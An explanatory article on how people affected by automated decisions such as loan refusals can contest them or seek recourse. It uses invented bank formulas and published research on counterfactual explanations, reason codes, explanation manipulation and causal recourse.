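# How people affected by AI decisions can contest and change them

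## Automated decisions and what an affected person can ask for

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or help decide, how an organisation treats an individual. Banks use it on loan applications, employers on CVs and welfare agencies on benefit claims. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the software and is responsible for the result. The affected person is the individual being decided about, who did not build or choose the system. After a refusal, that person often learns little about the reason and even less about what to do next. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several remedies, and European data protection law already includes a right to contest some automated decisions. The remedies differ most in whether they assume the refusal was correct.

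### From features to a decision

A lender cannot know on the day of the application whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features, which are recorded facts about the person such as income or past defaults. A model combines the features into a score. The lender approves applicants whose score reaches a set threshold and refuses the rest.

Take an invented bank with an invented formula:

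score = income in thousands + 2 × years in current job − 3 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. One applicant earns 38,000 a year, has spent 4 years in the same job and has 3 missed payments on record. The applicant's score is 38 + 8 − 9 = 37, so the bank refuses the loan. Each missed payment lowers the score by 3 points, as much as 3,000 of income or a year and a half in the job raises it. Models learned from past loans usually have many more features and no formula short enough to print, but the decision still comes from comparing a score with a threshold.

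Since March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA has offered a score of this kind, which adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. A person with no payment defaults on file gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is outstanding. Consumers can add up the points themselves, but the lender sets the threshold, and banks combine the score with other data.

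SCHUFA describes the score as completely transparent, which is fair for the calculation but less so for the company's wider scoring business. By SCHUFA's count, only about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one, though it expects about half of all customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reported on research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that found other models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. The headline of ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called them invisible scores. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), also collected complaints about the new score from people whose rating had dropped from very good to "good" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed.

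### Why a working model refuses people who would repay

A score describes people whose data resembles the applicant's. SCHUFA explains that for its older industry scores, it assigns each consumer to a statistical group of people whose data looked similar in the past. A score can therefore be accurate for the group but wrong for an individual in it.

Suppose that 85 of every 100 people who score 37 would repay, and 88 of every 100 who score 40. The bank accepts at most 12 defaults in 100, so it sets the threshold at 40. Even if the model is exactly right about both groups, 85 of every 100 applicants the bank refuses at 37 would have repaid. Lowering the threshold would let them borrow, but it would also let in more borrowers who default. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe setting such a threshold as accepting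 a certain inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when reasoning from past cases to a new one. They argue that how much of this risk to accept is an ethical choice the decision-maker has to make. A refusal can therefore follow the bank's policy exactly and still misjudge the applicant, a distinction they define formally.

Other errors come from information the features leave out. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from lifestyle and basic health history. It rates a vegan patient, Yaojun, as high risk. The reasoning would be sensible for most vegans, because their diet tends to contain less iron and iron deficiency often leads to fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is 95 percent accurate, he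 has good reason to think he is among the 5 percent it gets wrong. The invented bank's formula similarly leaves out the reason someone missed a payment.

The record can also be false. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes a person whose file shows a default on a loan that the person repaid on time and in full. If one of the applicant's three missed payments never happened, the true score is 38 + 8 − 6 = 40, and the applicant qualifies for a loan under the bank's own rule.

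### Four requests

A refused applicant might want any of four things, and a good answer to one can be useless for the others.

The broadest thing an affected person can ask for is a justification for the bank's using the system at all. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for questions about the model as a whole and the entire population it scores. One such question is whether the model is reliable, which can be judged only from its record over many cases and takes statistical training to assess. They therefore put the burden of proof on developers and decision-makers, and hold that the public is entitled to an assurance that competent people have checked the model. Justification also involves moral questions, such as whether the model predicts the right quantity. Developers may, for example, use health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

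*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Alfano, 2023), a short summary with the same title as the earlier paper, describes how Australia's government replaced manual fraud detection with an algorithmic process in 2016, in what became known as the Robodebt scheme. The process made nearly half a million false accusations of welfare fraud, and the people accused struggled to get a human being to listen. Alfano thinks that, given the system's shortcomings, it would have been better not to use it at all, an objection that correcting one person's debt does not address.

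A more modest request is to know why. In the example, the missed payments took away 9 points, and without them the applicant would have had 46. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that such an explanation differs from advice, and that either can exist without the other. "If you were younger, you would have got the loan" may explain a refusal, but the person cannot act on it. Advice can also fail to explain. Under the invented formula, the bank could advise the applicant to stay in the same job for another eighteen months. The sum would then be 38 + 11 − 9 = 40, so the advice works if nothing else changes, but it leaves out the missed payments, which were the main reason for the refusal. More seriously, because advice covers only features that people can change, it can hide a model's reliance on features they cannot, such as race.

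With the other two requests, the person wants a different answer from the bank. Contestation is a demand that the decision-maker review or reverse a decision it has already made, on the grounds that it is wrong. Recourse is an action the affected person can take to get a better decision in future, on the assumption that the current one is correct. Huang and Grote therefore call contestation backward-looking and recourse forward-looking. They are describing the aim of each, not the evidence used. A person might contest a refusal by citing a policy change that the decision-maker has approved but not yet applied, and advice about the future usually begins with a diagnosis of the old decision.

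Recourse also assumes that the applicant cooperates with the bank, accepting the refusal and trusting that the advice reflects how the model really works. Contestation is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake, and the bank may prefer that nobody finds it, since an exposed error can damage trust in the bank or bring liability. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation in the same way but expect less conflict. They think that few of these disputes are likely to reach a court, and that a bank that sincerely wants to lend to people who will repay has its own reason to reverse a refusal once it sees the evidence. Whether banks behave like that is an empirical question, and probably depends on how much they stand to lose from a reversal.

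The same information can often start either process. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan at an income of 41,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. An applicant who really earns 38,000 now has a target, but one who got a raise to 41,000 that the bank failed to record has grounds to contest the decision. Nothing in the model distinguishes the two cases. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore propose a refusal letter with two branches: a person whose circumstances already match the description can appeal to a named authority, and anyone else has until a stated date to make the changes. Their paper uses "recourse" for both branches and calls the second "recourse narrowly conceived", so the word has a broader meaning there than in most later work.

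*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) notes that recourse for a refused bank loan, the standard example in the field, does not appear to exist outside the literature. Actual refusals come with reason codes. Code 24, for instance, reads "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", without specifying how many cards are too many or what balance is too high. The German point tables are more specific, but they still don't give a lender's threshold.

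### Narrow and wide contestability

Contestability is the degree to which a system and the procedure around it give people the information and standing to contest its decisions. People disagree about how much of the system contestability should cover.

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as providing information that an affected layperson "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They use "revoked" as shorthand for remedies that include review, correction and a rerun. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the decision wrong. In the invented case, a bank statement showing that one of the three "missed" payments arrived on time would be enough. The information doesn't have to be an explanation, since a figure for how uncertain the model was about this applicant might help just as much. Huang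 and Grote assume that no human takes part in the decision, and concede that this is often unrealistic. If an employee makes the final decision, the applicant also has to find out what the employee did with the model's output.

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) call for much more. They describe a contestable system as one open to human intervention throughout its life, during design and development as well as after a decision. In a systematic literature review, they identified five features of such systems, including explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. They also identified six practices for the organisations that build and run these systems, including quality assurance after deployment and third-party oversight. At the invented bank, borrowers could then dispute the formula before it refused anyone,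 and ask why one missed payment should weigh as much as 3,000 of income.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) treats contestation more broadly, as a social practice that can include whistleblowing or rejecting an AI system outright. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) connect the range of meanings given to contestation with regulation, which has technical, legal and organisational sides.

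Huang and Grote object that the wide definition includes much of what they call justification, although the information that would justify a model for a whole population may be quite unlike the information one refused person needs. That seems right as a point about design, since a validation report on a million loans will not tell an applicant that the bank has miscounted the missed payments. But the narrow definition leaves the affected person to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* holds that the operator should have to show that a contested decision was fair. Some faults are also hard to see from a single case. If the bank chose its weights badly, an applicant with an accurate file still has nothing to correct.

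### Why recourse matters

Contestation needs little argument, since few people would defend leaving a known mistake in place. A duty to advise someone after correctly refusing them is less obvious, and philosophers have offered two main grounds for it.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from the fact that people plan, doing one thing in order to do another, sometimes over decades. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, so that they can drive to a well-paid job and look after a family. A refusal at the first step threatens all the later ones. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42 percent of people whose driving licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to road safety, reported losing their jobs. Among those who lost a job, 45 percent could not find another, and 88 percent of those who did earned less. People so exposed to small shocks have little reason to plan unless they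 can count on some way to recover.

On this view, therefore, a standing ability to get decisions reversed matters more than any single reversal. The paper calls recourse a "modally robust good", the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for something that provides its benefit across many possible circumstances. Friendship is the model, because a friend favours you now and would still do so if your luck turned. As an alternative, the paper offers a parallel argument from Kantian dignity, based on the human capacity to set goals and direct one's own life. Both arguments support correcting errors as much as giving advice. The paper notes that someone with faulty records and no hope of appeal is at least as badly off as someone facing accurate decisions that nobody can work out how to change.

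Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept that recourse may serve agency but find it unclear how this helps a designer choose which advice to give. They turn to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to be or do things they value. A formal possibility is not enough, because disability, discrimination and even climate affect what people can do with the same resources.

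Applied to the invented bank, the test is demanding. "Earn 3,000 more" is a real option for an applicant whose employer is offering overtime, but not for one who spends every evening caring for a parent. On the capability view, the second applicant does not have recourse, even though the bank's letter lists a change to make. The approach also favours offering several distinct routes, some quicker and some cheaper, because the bank rarely knows which of them a given person could take. People need not like the advice or follow it, but they must be able to follow it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also insist that a system that offers recourse must still meet every other ethical standard that applies to it, so good advice does not excuse a bad decision.

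## Counterfactual explanations and who chooses them

For the invented bank, anyone can work out by hand what would have turned the refusal into an approval. For a model with hundreds of features and no printable formula, finding such a change requires a search. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the search method that started the field. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that more than 350 algorithms have followed. But a refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and the applicant receives only one or a few, so somebody has to choose which ones to give.

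### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual explanation by the method of Wachter and colleagues, the decision-maker looks for the imaginary applicant who most resembles the real one and whom the model would approve. The search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's actual features: an income of 38 (in thousands), 4 years in the job and 3 missed payments. The imaginary applicant is x′, whose features the search can change. The model gives that applicant the score f(x′), and y′ is the target score, here 40. The squared part measures how far the imaginary applicant's score is from the target, and d measures how far that applicant is from the real one.

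The number λ sets how heavily missing the target counts. Suppose only income may change, and each extra 1,000 adds one eighth to the distance. With λ at 0.1, the expression is smallest at a raise of 2,375, which leaves the applicant short of the threshold. With λ at 1 the best raise is about 2,940, and with λ at 10 it is about 2,994. Wachter and colleagues keep increasing λ until the result is close enough to the target. They also run the search from several random starting points, because with a complicated model it can get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

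For this applicant, the search could return any of three simple answers: 3,000 more in income, one fewer missed payment, or another year and a half in the job (two years if the bank counts only full years).

The method is easy to implement because it reuses the tools of training. The search adjusts the data while holding the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training, and Wachter and colleagues found that any software able to train a model could run the search about equally well. The result is also easy to read. Wachter and colleagues point out that a modern image-recognition network can have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. A counterfactual explanation leaves out the parameters, so the applicant has nothing technical to learn and the company keeps its trade secrets. They hoped these short explanations would help people understand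 a decision, contest it and get a better one later. They wanted decision-makers to give one with every decision, favourable or not, even where a human had taken part.

Counterfactual explanations take their form from philosophers' work on knowledge. If someone would stop believing p on learning that q was false, then q explains the belief, but the belief may still be silly. For example, someone might trust a person for being a Capricorn. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even an explanation that clashes with common sense points only to an error somewhere near the applicant's case, not necessarily in it.

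### What counts as near

Income comes in thousands and missed payments in ones, so the distance d needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. To calculate it for income, the bank finds the median income in its data, measures how far each person's income is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

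Suppose two banks use the same formula but have different customers. At Bank A, the MAD is 8 for income, 3 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments. Among Bank B's customers, incomes vary less and years in the job vary more, so its MADs are 4, 5 and 1.

| Change that reaches 40 | Distance at Bank A | Distance at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 more income | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 more years in the job | 0.5 | 0.3 |
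| One missed payment fewer | 1 | 1 |

Bank A would tell the applicant to earn more, and Bank B would tell the same applicant to stay put. Both explanations are true at both banks, and neither the applicant nor the formula accounts for the difference. If more than half of a bank's customers had never missed a payment, the MAD for that feature would be zero, and the bank would have to choose another scale to avoid dividing by zero.

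The formula for distance matters as well as the scale. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce an answer that changes one or two features, while adding up squared differences spreads the change across all of them. With squared distances and no scaling, the nearest approved profile to the invented applicant's has an income 214 higher, about five more months in the job and 0.64 fewer missed payments. No real applicant could have this profile, because missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

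Wachter and colleagues had the same trouble with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Then they asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unscaled squared distance gave an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The MAD distance gave an exam score of 34.9 and left the grades unchanged. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the searches returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the researchers restricted them to 0 or 1.

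The final explanations for two Black students included being white as well as a higher exam score, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' explanations never included race, although the same network had scored them. So an applicant can't rule out that the model used race just because their explanation leaves it out.

Wachter and colleagues offer the MAD distance only as a sensible first choice, to be adapted to the subject and task. They add that the smallest change by this measure may not be the most helpful to hear about, since some features are harder to change than others.

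### Lists of principal reasons

American lenders have long explained refusals with reason codes, which list the principal reasons, usually no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that an entry can read "length of residence" without indicating whether the residence was too short or too long. Such a list explains why the lender refused more than how the applicant could get approved.

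According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), companies typically compile these lists with feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, and put the highest-scoring features in the letter. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to the applicant's, and uses the simple model to measure each feature's importance. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and uses a rule from game theory to assign each a share of the result. Neither method accounts for what people can change, so a list may include the applicant's age.

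Attribution also requires a choice. The official commentary on the American rules, which Barocas and colleagues quote, suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant to the invented bank earns 45,000, has 5 years in the job and has missed 1 payment. Compared with that average, the refused applicant loses 7 points on income, 6 on missed payments and 2 on years in the job, so income is first on the list of reasons. Suppose also that people who only just pass average 36,000 in income, 5 years in the job and 2 missed payments. Compared with them, the applicant loses 3 points on missed payments and 2 on years in the job, but gains 2 on income. Income is then no longer on the list, even though Bank A's nearest counterfactual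 was a higher income. For a weighted sum like this one, SHAP scores are the same differences from an average, so they also depend on whom the bank picks for comparison.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note more generally that different explanation methods can give different explanations, and that a single method can give several.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people more than another kind of feedback. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. They saw the employer's feedback, which was either one counterfactual or a list of the three most important skills, and picked courses to help the student reapply successfully as soon as possible. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 100 participants, 78.5 percent of reapplications succeeded with the counterfactual and 77.2 percent with the list,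 which is no real difference.

The results depended on the timetable of courses, which the algorithm that generated the feedback didn't take into account, much as a bank has no information about an applicant's childcare. When the recommended courses ran late, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list, where 2 was the best possible result and 3 the worst. Most participants simply followed the counterfactual. Still, 74 percent said they preferred it, often because it gave exact numbers. The task was artificial, with participants planning for imaginary students, but the results are a reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

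### What a short explanation takes for granted

The late courses illustrate a wider problem. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that both counterfactuals and reason lists rely on, and most of them can be false for the invented bank's advice to earn 3,000 more.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. People raise their income by changing jobs, working longer hours or asking for a raise, and these actions affect other features. If the applicant takes a new job at 41,000, the years in the current job fall to zero and the score becomes 41 + 0 − 9 = 32, five points lower than before. In a new job, the applicant would need 49,000 to qualify. An applicant who stays for a year and gets a raise of only 1,000 scores 39 + 10 − 9 = 40 and qualifies. The advice was correct if nothing else changed, but the applicant can't tell from a letter that mentions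 only income that changing jobs can lower the score.

The method also assumes that the training data can put different features on a common scale. Barocas and colleagues describe one lender whose data equates a year in the job with $5,000 of income and another whose data equates it with $10,000. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort this applicant would need to make the change, and that varies from person to person.

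A further assumption is that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance has a good reason to ignore advice to stay in their current one. A higher income helps with much more than the loan, so it may be the better goal even when a smaller change would be enough to get the loan.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same while the person acts on the advice, but lenders routinely retrain their models. The model also has to keep favouring applicants as they move further in the advised direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant told to stay longer in a job could stay too long. Finally, the model has to give a yes or a no, whereas real lenders also set interest rates. A borrower who wants only a low-interest loan learns little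 from being told how to qualify for a high-interest one.

A lender could avoid some of these failures by learning more about applicants, including their health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to give up their privacy. People confide in lawyers without feeling less free, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest and lenders generally don't.

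### Choosing in the decision-maker's interest

Choosing among true explanations is a source of power as well as a technical nuisance. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that has to pick a target interest rate before it can explain how to get a loan. It could let the applicant name a rate, pick the one it thinks is right for the applicant, or pick the one that earns the lender the most.

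In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) gave the name "explanation hacking" to a decision-maker's practice of picking, from the available true explanations, those that suit its own interests. The name echoes p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that happens to give a significant result. Suppose the invented bank knows that its records of missed payments are unreliable. If it tells the applicant that one missed payment fewer would have been enough, the applicant may check the dates and find a mistake. If it truthfully says that earning 3,000 more would have been enough, the applicant probably won't check them.

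The incentive could also be commercial. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that would combine explanations with targeted advertising so that companies could earn money from explaining decisions. An applicant told that a higher income would have helped might then see an advertisement for a training course. The advertisement might be useful, but the platform would have a reason to favour explanations it could pair with advertisements.

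The choice of counterfactual is more serious when discrimination is involved. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer's model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, a search for the nearest counterfactual will tell him only about experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be entitled to rely on the counterfactual about race, because the notion of a smallest change is too shaky to determine which facts he may use. Useful advice on getting a different decision leaves out features such as race, so one explanation will rarely serve both recourse and a complaint of discrimination.

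Checking every relevant possibility is hard because attributes have to be changed in combination as well as one at a time. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Only changing both attributes together reveals the problem. With two yes-or-no attributes there are three possible changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

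A dishonest model owner can deceive an outside auditor who, for instance, computes explanations for many refused men and women and compares how much each group would have to change. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). Using data about loans and violent crime, they built models whose explanations looked equally demanding for different groups, although the owner could offer a favoured group changes 2 to 20 times smaller. The manipulation did not make the models less accurate. An auditor therefore can't take equal-looking explanations as proof of equal treatment. The study used research data and did not report any company doing this, and it covered a common family of search methods that includes the one from Wachter and colleagues.

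### Taking the choice away from the decision-maker

Slack and colleagues made explanations harder to manipulate by adding random noise to the starting point of the search, limiting the features it could use, or simplifying the model. An auditor would need some control over the search or the model to insist on any of these measures. Barocas and colleagues make a more basic demand, that decision-makers disclose how they generate explanations. At the two invented banks, this would at least let an applicant see that the conflicting advice came from different scales. Barocas and colleagues also suggest considering a legal duty on decision-makers to choose explanations in the affected person's best interests, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

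Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim to help people understand the decision instead of steering them towards some action. If missed payments were the main reason for a rejection, the bank should tell the applicant so, even if getting a raise would be an easier way to qualify. Huang and Grote think this is still too limited for someone who wants to contest the decision. Race might make the difference between approval and rejection without being the main reason. A person should be able to object to that, but an explanation of only the main reason would leave race out.

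The most popular reply is to give people several different explanations. Wachter and colleagues suggested this, and their method can produce the set by repeating its search from random starting points. Upadhyay and colleagues tested a modest version, with two counterfactuals, in another experiment that had 102 participants in the analysis. The two counterfactuals led to successful reapplications 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent for the list of skills. When one of the two fitted the timetable, participants also finished sooner than with the list, in 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34. When neither fitted, they took much longer than with the list, 2.95 semesters compared with 2.36. A second option helps if it suits the person, but a bank that chooses both options can't ensure that it will.

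The affected person knows which changes are realistic, and could have more say in which counterfactuals are used. Barocas and colleagues discuss systems that ask people which features they are willing to change, and simulators such as the one from the American company Credit Karma, which lets users try out changes to their credit record. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

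Companies have a reason to resist, because every answer reveals part of the model. An applicant to the invented bank might know that the score is a weighted sum, and learn that 3,000 more in income, another year and a half in the job or one fewer missed payment would each close the same gap. The applicant could then work out the relative weights and the threshold, and predict the bank's decision about anyone. Working out a complicated model takes many more questions, but Barocas and colleagues expect that firms worried about copying or gaming will still restrict how far people can explore. SCHUFA's published point table shows that a scoring company can sometimes accept this much openness, at least for one of its models.

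## Recourse: finding an action that changes the next decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a past decision, but that may not be useful advice for changing the next one. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, illustrates the difference with a student who answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails the exam. Answering A to question 3 and B to question 6 might have been enough to pass, but knowing that won't help with next week's resit. The student needs to know which parts of the course to study. Similarly, to turn "You would have qualified with an income of 41,000" into advice, someone has to work out which actions are open to the applicant, what else those actions would change and how hard they would be.

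### The cheapest action that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features within their control. They find the advice by solving

min over a in A(x): cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve

Here x stands for the applicant's current features and a for an action, which is a list of changes to those features. The action set A(x) contains every action available to someone with those features, and the cost function measures how hard each one is. The condition on the right requires the model f to approve the applicant after the changes. The solution is the easiest action that leads to approval.

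Someone has to decide, feature by feature, which changes the action set allows. Nobody can change their age. People can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and they can reduce their number of credit cards, but only to a whole number. Marital status can change, but a lender shouldn't advise people to change it. The invented applicant's three missed payments stay on record until the bank stops counting them, so "one missed payment fewer" correctly explains the refusal but can't serve as advice.

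For models that add up weighted features, like the invented bank's, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, a standard technique for choosing among whole-number options. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second per person to find the easiest action or prove that none existed. They run it repeatedly, each time ruling out the combinations of features already used, to produce a list of options they call a flipset.

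The advice is sensible only if the model and the action set are. In one of the paper's demonstrations, every feature except age and number of dependants could be changed. The flipset for a 28-year-old includes having one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue. An extra late payment evidently improved the model's score, and the action set did not exclude it.

The paper measures cost in percentiles, meaning a person's rank among the people the model scores. Suppose a raise of 3,000 would move the invented applicant past 8 percent of the bank's customers, and another year and a half in the job would move them past 6 percent. A raise of 1,000 plus one more year would also reach a score of 40, with moves of 3 percent for income and 4 percent for time in the job. One of the paper's cost functions counts only the largest move, so the three options have costs of 8, 6 and 4, and the combination has the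 lowest cost even though the applicant has to do two things. A second function adds up the moves and gives more weight to those near the top, so going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has more than six times the cost of going from the 50th to the 55th.

### Actions have side effects

Adding a to x treats each feature as if it could move alone. But changing jobs for higher pay also resets the years in the current job, which is why the invented applicant would need 49,000 in a new job, not 41,000. With a lower salary, the applicant would have to wait while the score rose by 2 points a year. If pay stays the same afterwards and the applicant misses no more payments, the options look like this:

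| Action | Score at first | Reaches 40 after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no raise | 37 | 18 months |
| Stay, raise of 1,000 | 38 | 1 year |
| New job at 41,000 | 32 | 4 years |
| New job at 45,000 | 36 | 2 years |
| New job at 49,000 | 40 | no wait |

A job paying 7,000 more would delay the loan by six months compared with staying put.

Wachter and colleagues had suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) developed a general method that accounts for side effects using a structural causal model. The model has one equation per feature, which calculates that feature from its causes and a background term for unrecorded factors.

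In their example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, for a total of $200,000. If each feature could change alone, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people who earn more also save more:

savings = 0.3 × salary + background

The lender first calculates the background term from the applicant's record, which gives 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It then sets the salary to a new value, say 85,000, and recalculates the savings as 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The new total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual explanation.

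The corrected problem is

min over A: cost(A; x), subject to f(x after A and all its effects) = approve

The effort of recourse includes only the changes a person makes directly. Those changes can alter other features without further effort, which may help or hurt the person's chance of a better decision. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on only the features changed in a counterfactual explanation is, in general, guaranteed to produce the desired decision only if those features don't affect any others.

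They also tested the method on 50 people in German credit data whom a model had rated as risky. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals, as in the older method, required on average 39 percent more effort than the new method's actions with one kind of model and 65 percent more with another. Under the older method, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the new one, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less. These percentages are calculated rather than observed, because the researchers chose the formula for effort and estimated the causal equations themselves, and nobody actually took the recommended actions.

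The job change doesn't quite fit this scheme. Taking a new job raises someone's pay and reduces their time in the job, but neither change causes the other. Karimi and colleagues mention this case and leave it to later work. The invented bank could handle it by listing "take a new job at a given salary" as an action that sets both features, but only if somebody thought to include it.

### Why trustworthy causal models are rare

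The bank can't read the causal equations directly from its records. People who have been in a job longer probably tend to earn more, so the records would link higher income with more years in the job. But when an applicant leaves for a better-paid job, their income rises and their years in the job fall.

Experts can often draw a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others, but the exact equations for those effects are harder to establish. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. Even a randomised experiment may not provide enough information to guarantee it.

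For example, suppose an employer gives raises to a random half of its staff, and afterward half of those who got raises save money, as do half of those who didn't. The result would be the same whether raises had no effect on anyone's saving or turned every saver into a spender and every spender into a saver. But a spender who asks whether a raise would lead them to save should be told "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

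Karimi and colleagues offer two methods that recommend actions without guaranteeing they will work. One averages over many possible equations that fit the data, and the other estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. With either method, the lender can add a safety margin by recommending a somewhat larger change. Both methods still need a causal graph. In tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic loan data, they gave more reliable recommendations than methods that relied on a single estimated model, but a lender using them could honestly tell applicants only that the advice would probably work.

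Some decisions don't fit a structural causal model. Beretta gives the example of a competition that selects the ten best participants. Each person's result depends on everyone else's, and if every participant gained five points, the same ten would win. Hiring for a fixed number of posts is much the same, so advice that would work for one rejected candidate might not work if all of them followed it.

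### Who decides what is hard

Whoever builds or runs the tool normally supplies the cost function. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a move of one percentile as equally difficult for every feature, though they let an expert change the weights. Their functions are more realistic than a plain distance, but they are based on a population and may not reflect how difficult a change is for the person receiving the advice.

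Beretta imagines two people who are both advised to raise their monthly salary by $700. This is a raise of about 9 percent for the one who earns $8,000 and 58 percent for the one who earns $1,200. A simple distance measure, which counts only the dollar change, treats both raises as equally hard. Percentiles can reflect the different starting points, but simple percentile shifts still treat losing income as being as hard as gaining it. They also leave out unrecorded circumstances, such as caring for a relative, having no transport or living where there are few jobs.

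Which action suits a person also depends on how long each one takes. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for another six months. A borrower who would need six months of gruelling work to get the raise might as well wait. Someone who needs credit now and can move straight into a better-paid job may prefer to do that. A cost function calculated only from income and time in the job cannot distinguish these borrowers.

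A lender could use people's choices to correct its assumptions about how hard each change is. In another of Beretta's examples, a credit-scoring system treats getting a degree as easier than changing jobs, but users keep choosing to change jobs. Most tools, however, keep their cost functions fixed after deployment. Beretta's own tool, Feature Space Navigator, has no predefined cost function. Users move sliders to change their features, watch how the model's prediction responds and judge for themselves what is realistic. Beretta's examples on standard datasets show that the tool can produce flexible options, but not whether people end up with better plans.

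### Fitting the advice to the person

A less open-ended approach is to ask people about their limits before calculating any advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which rule a feature out for a particular person, from soft constraints, which make it more or less difficult to change. A loan applicant who cares for a parent every evening might rule out earning more but rate asking for a smaller loan as easy. Each person then has their own action set and cost weights in the optimisation problem. People could state their constraints by sorting features into possible and impossible to change, ranking them by difficulty or scoring them on a scale.

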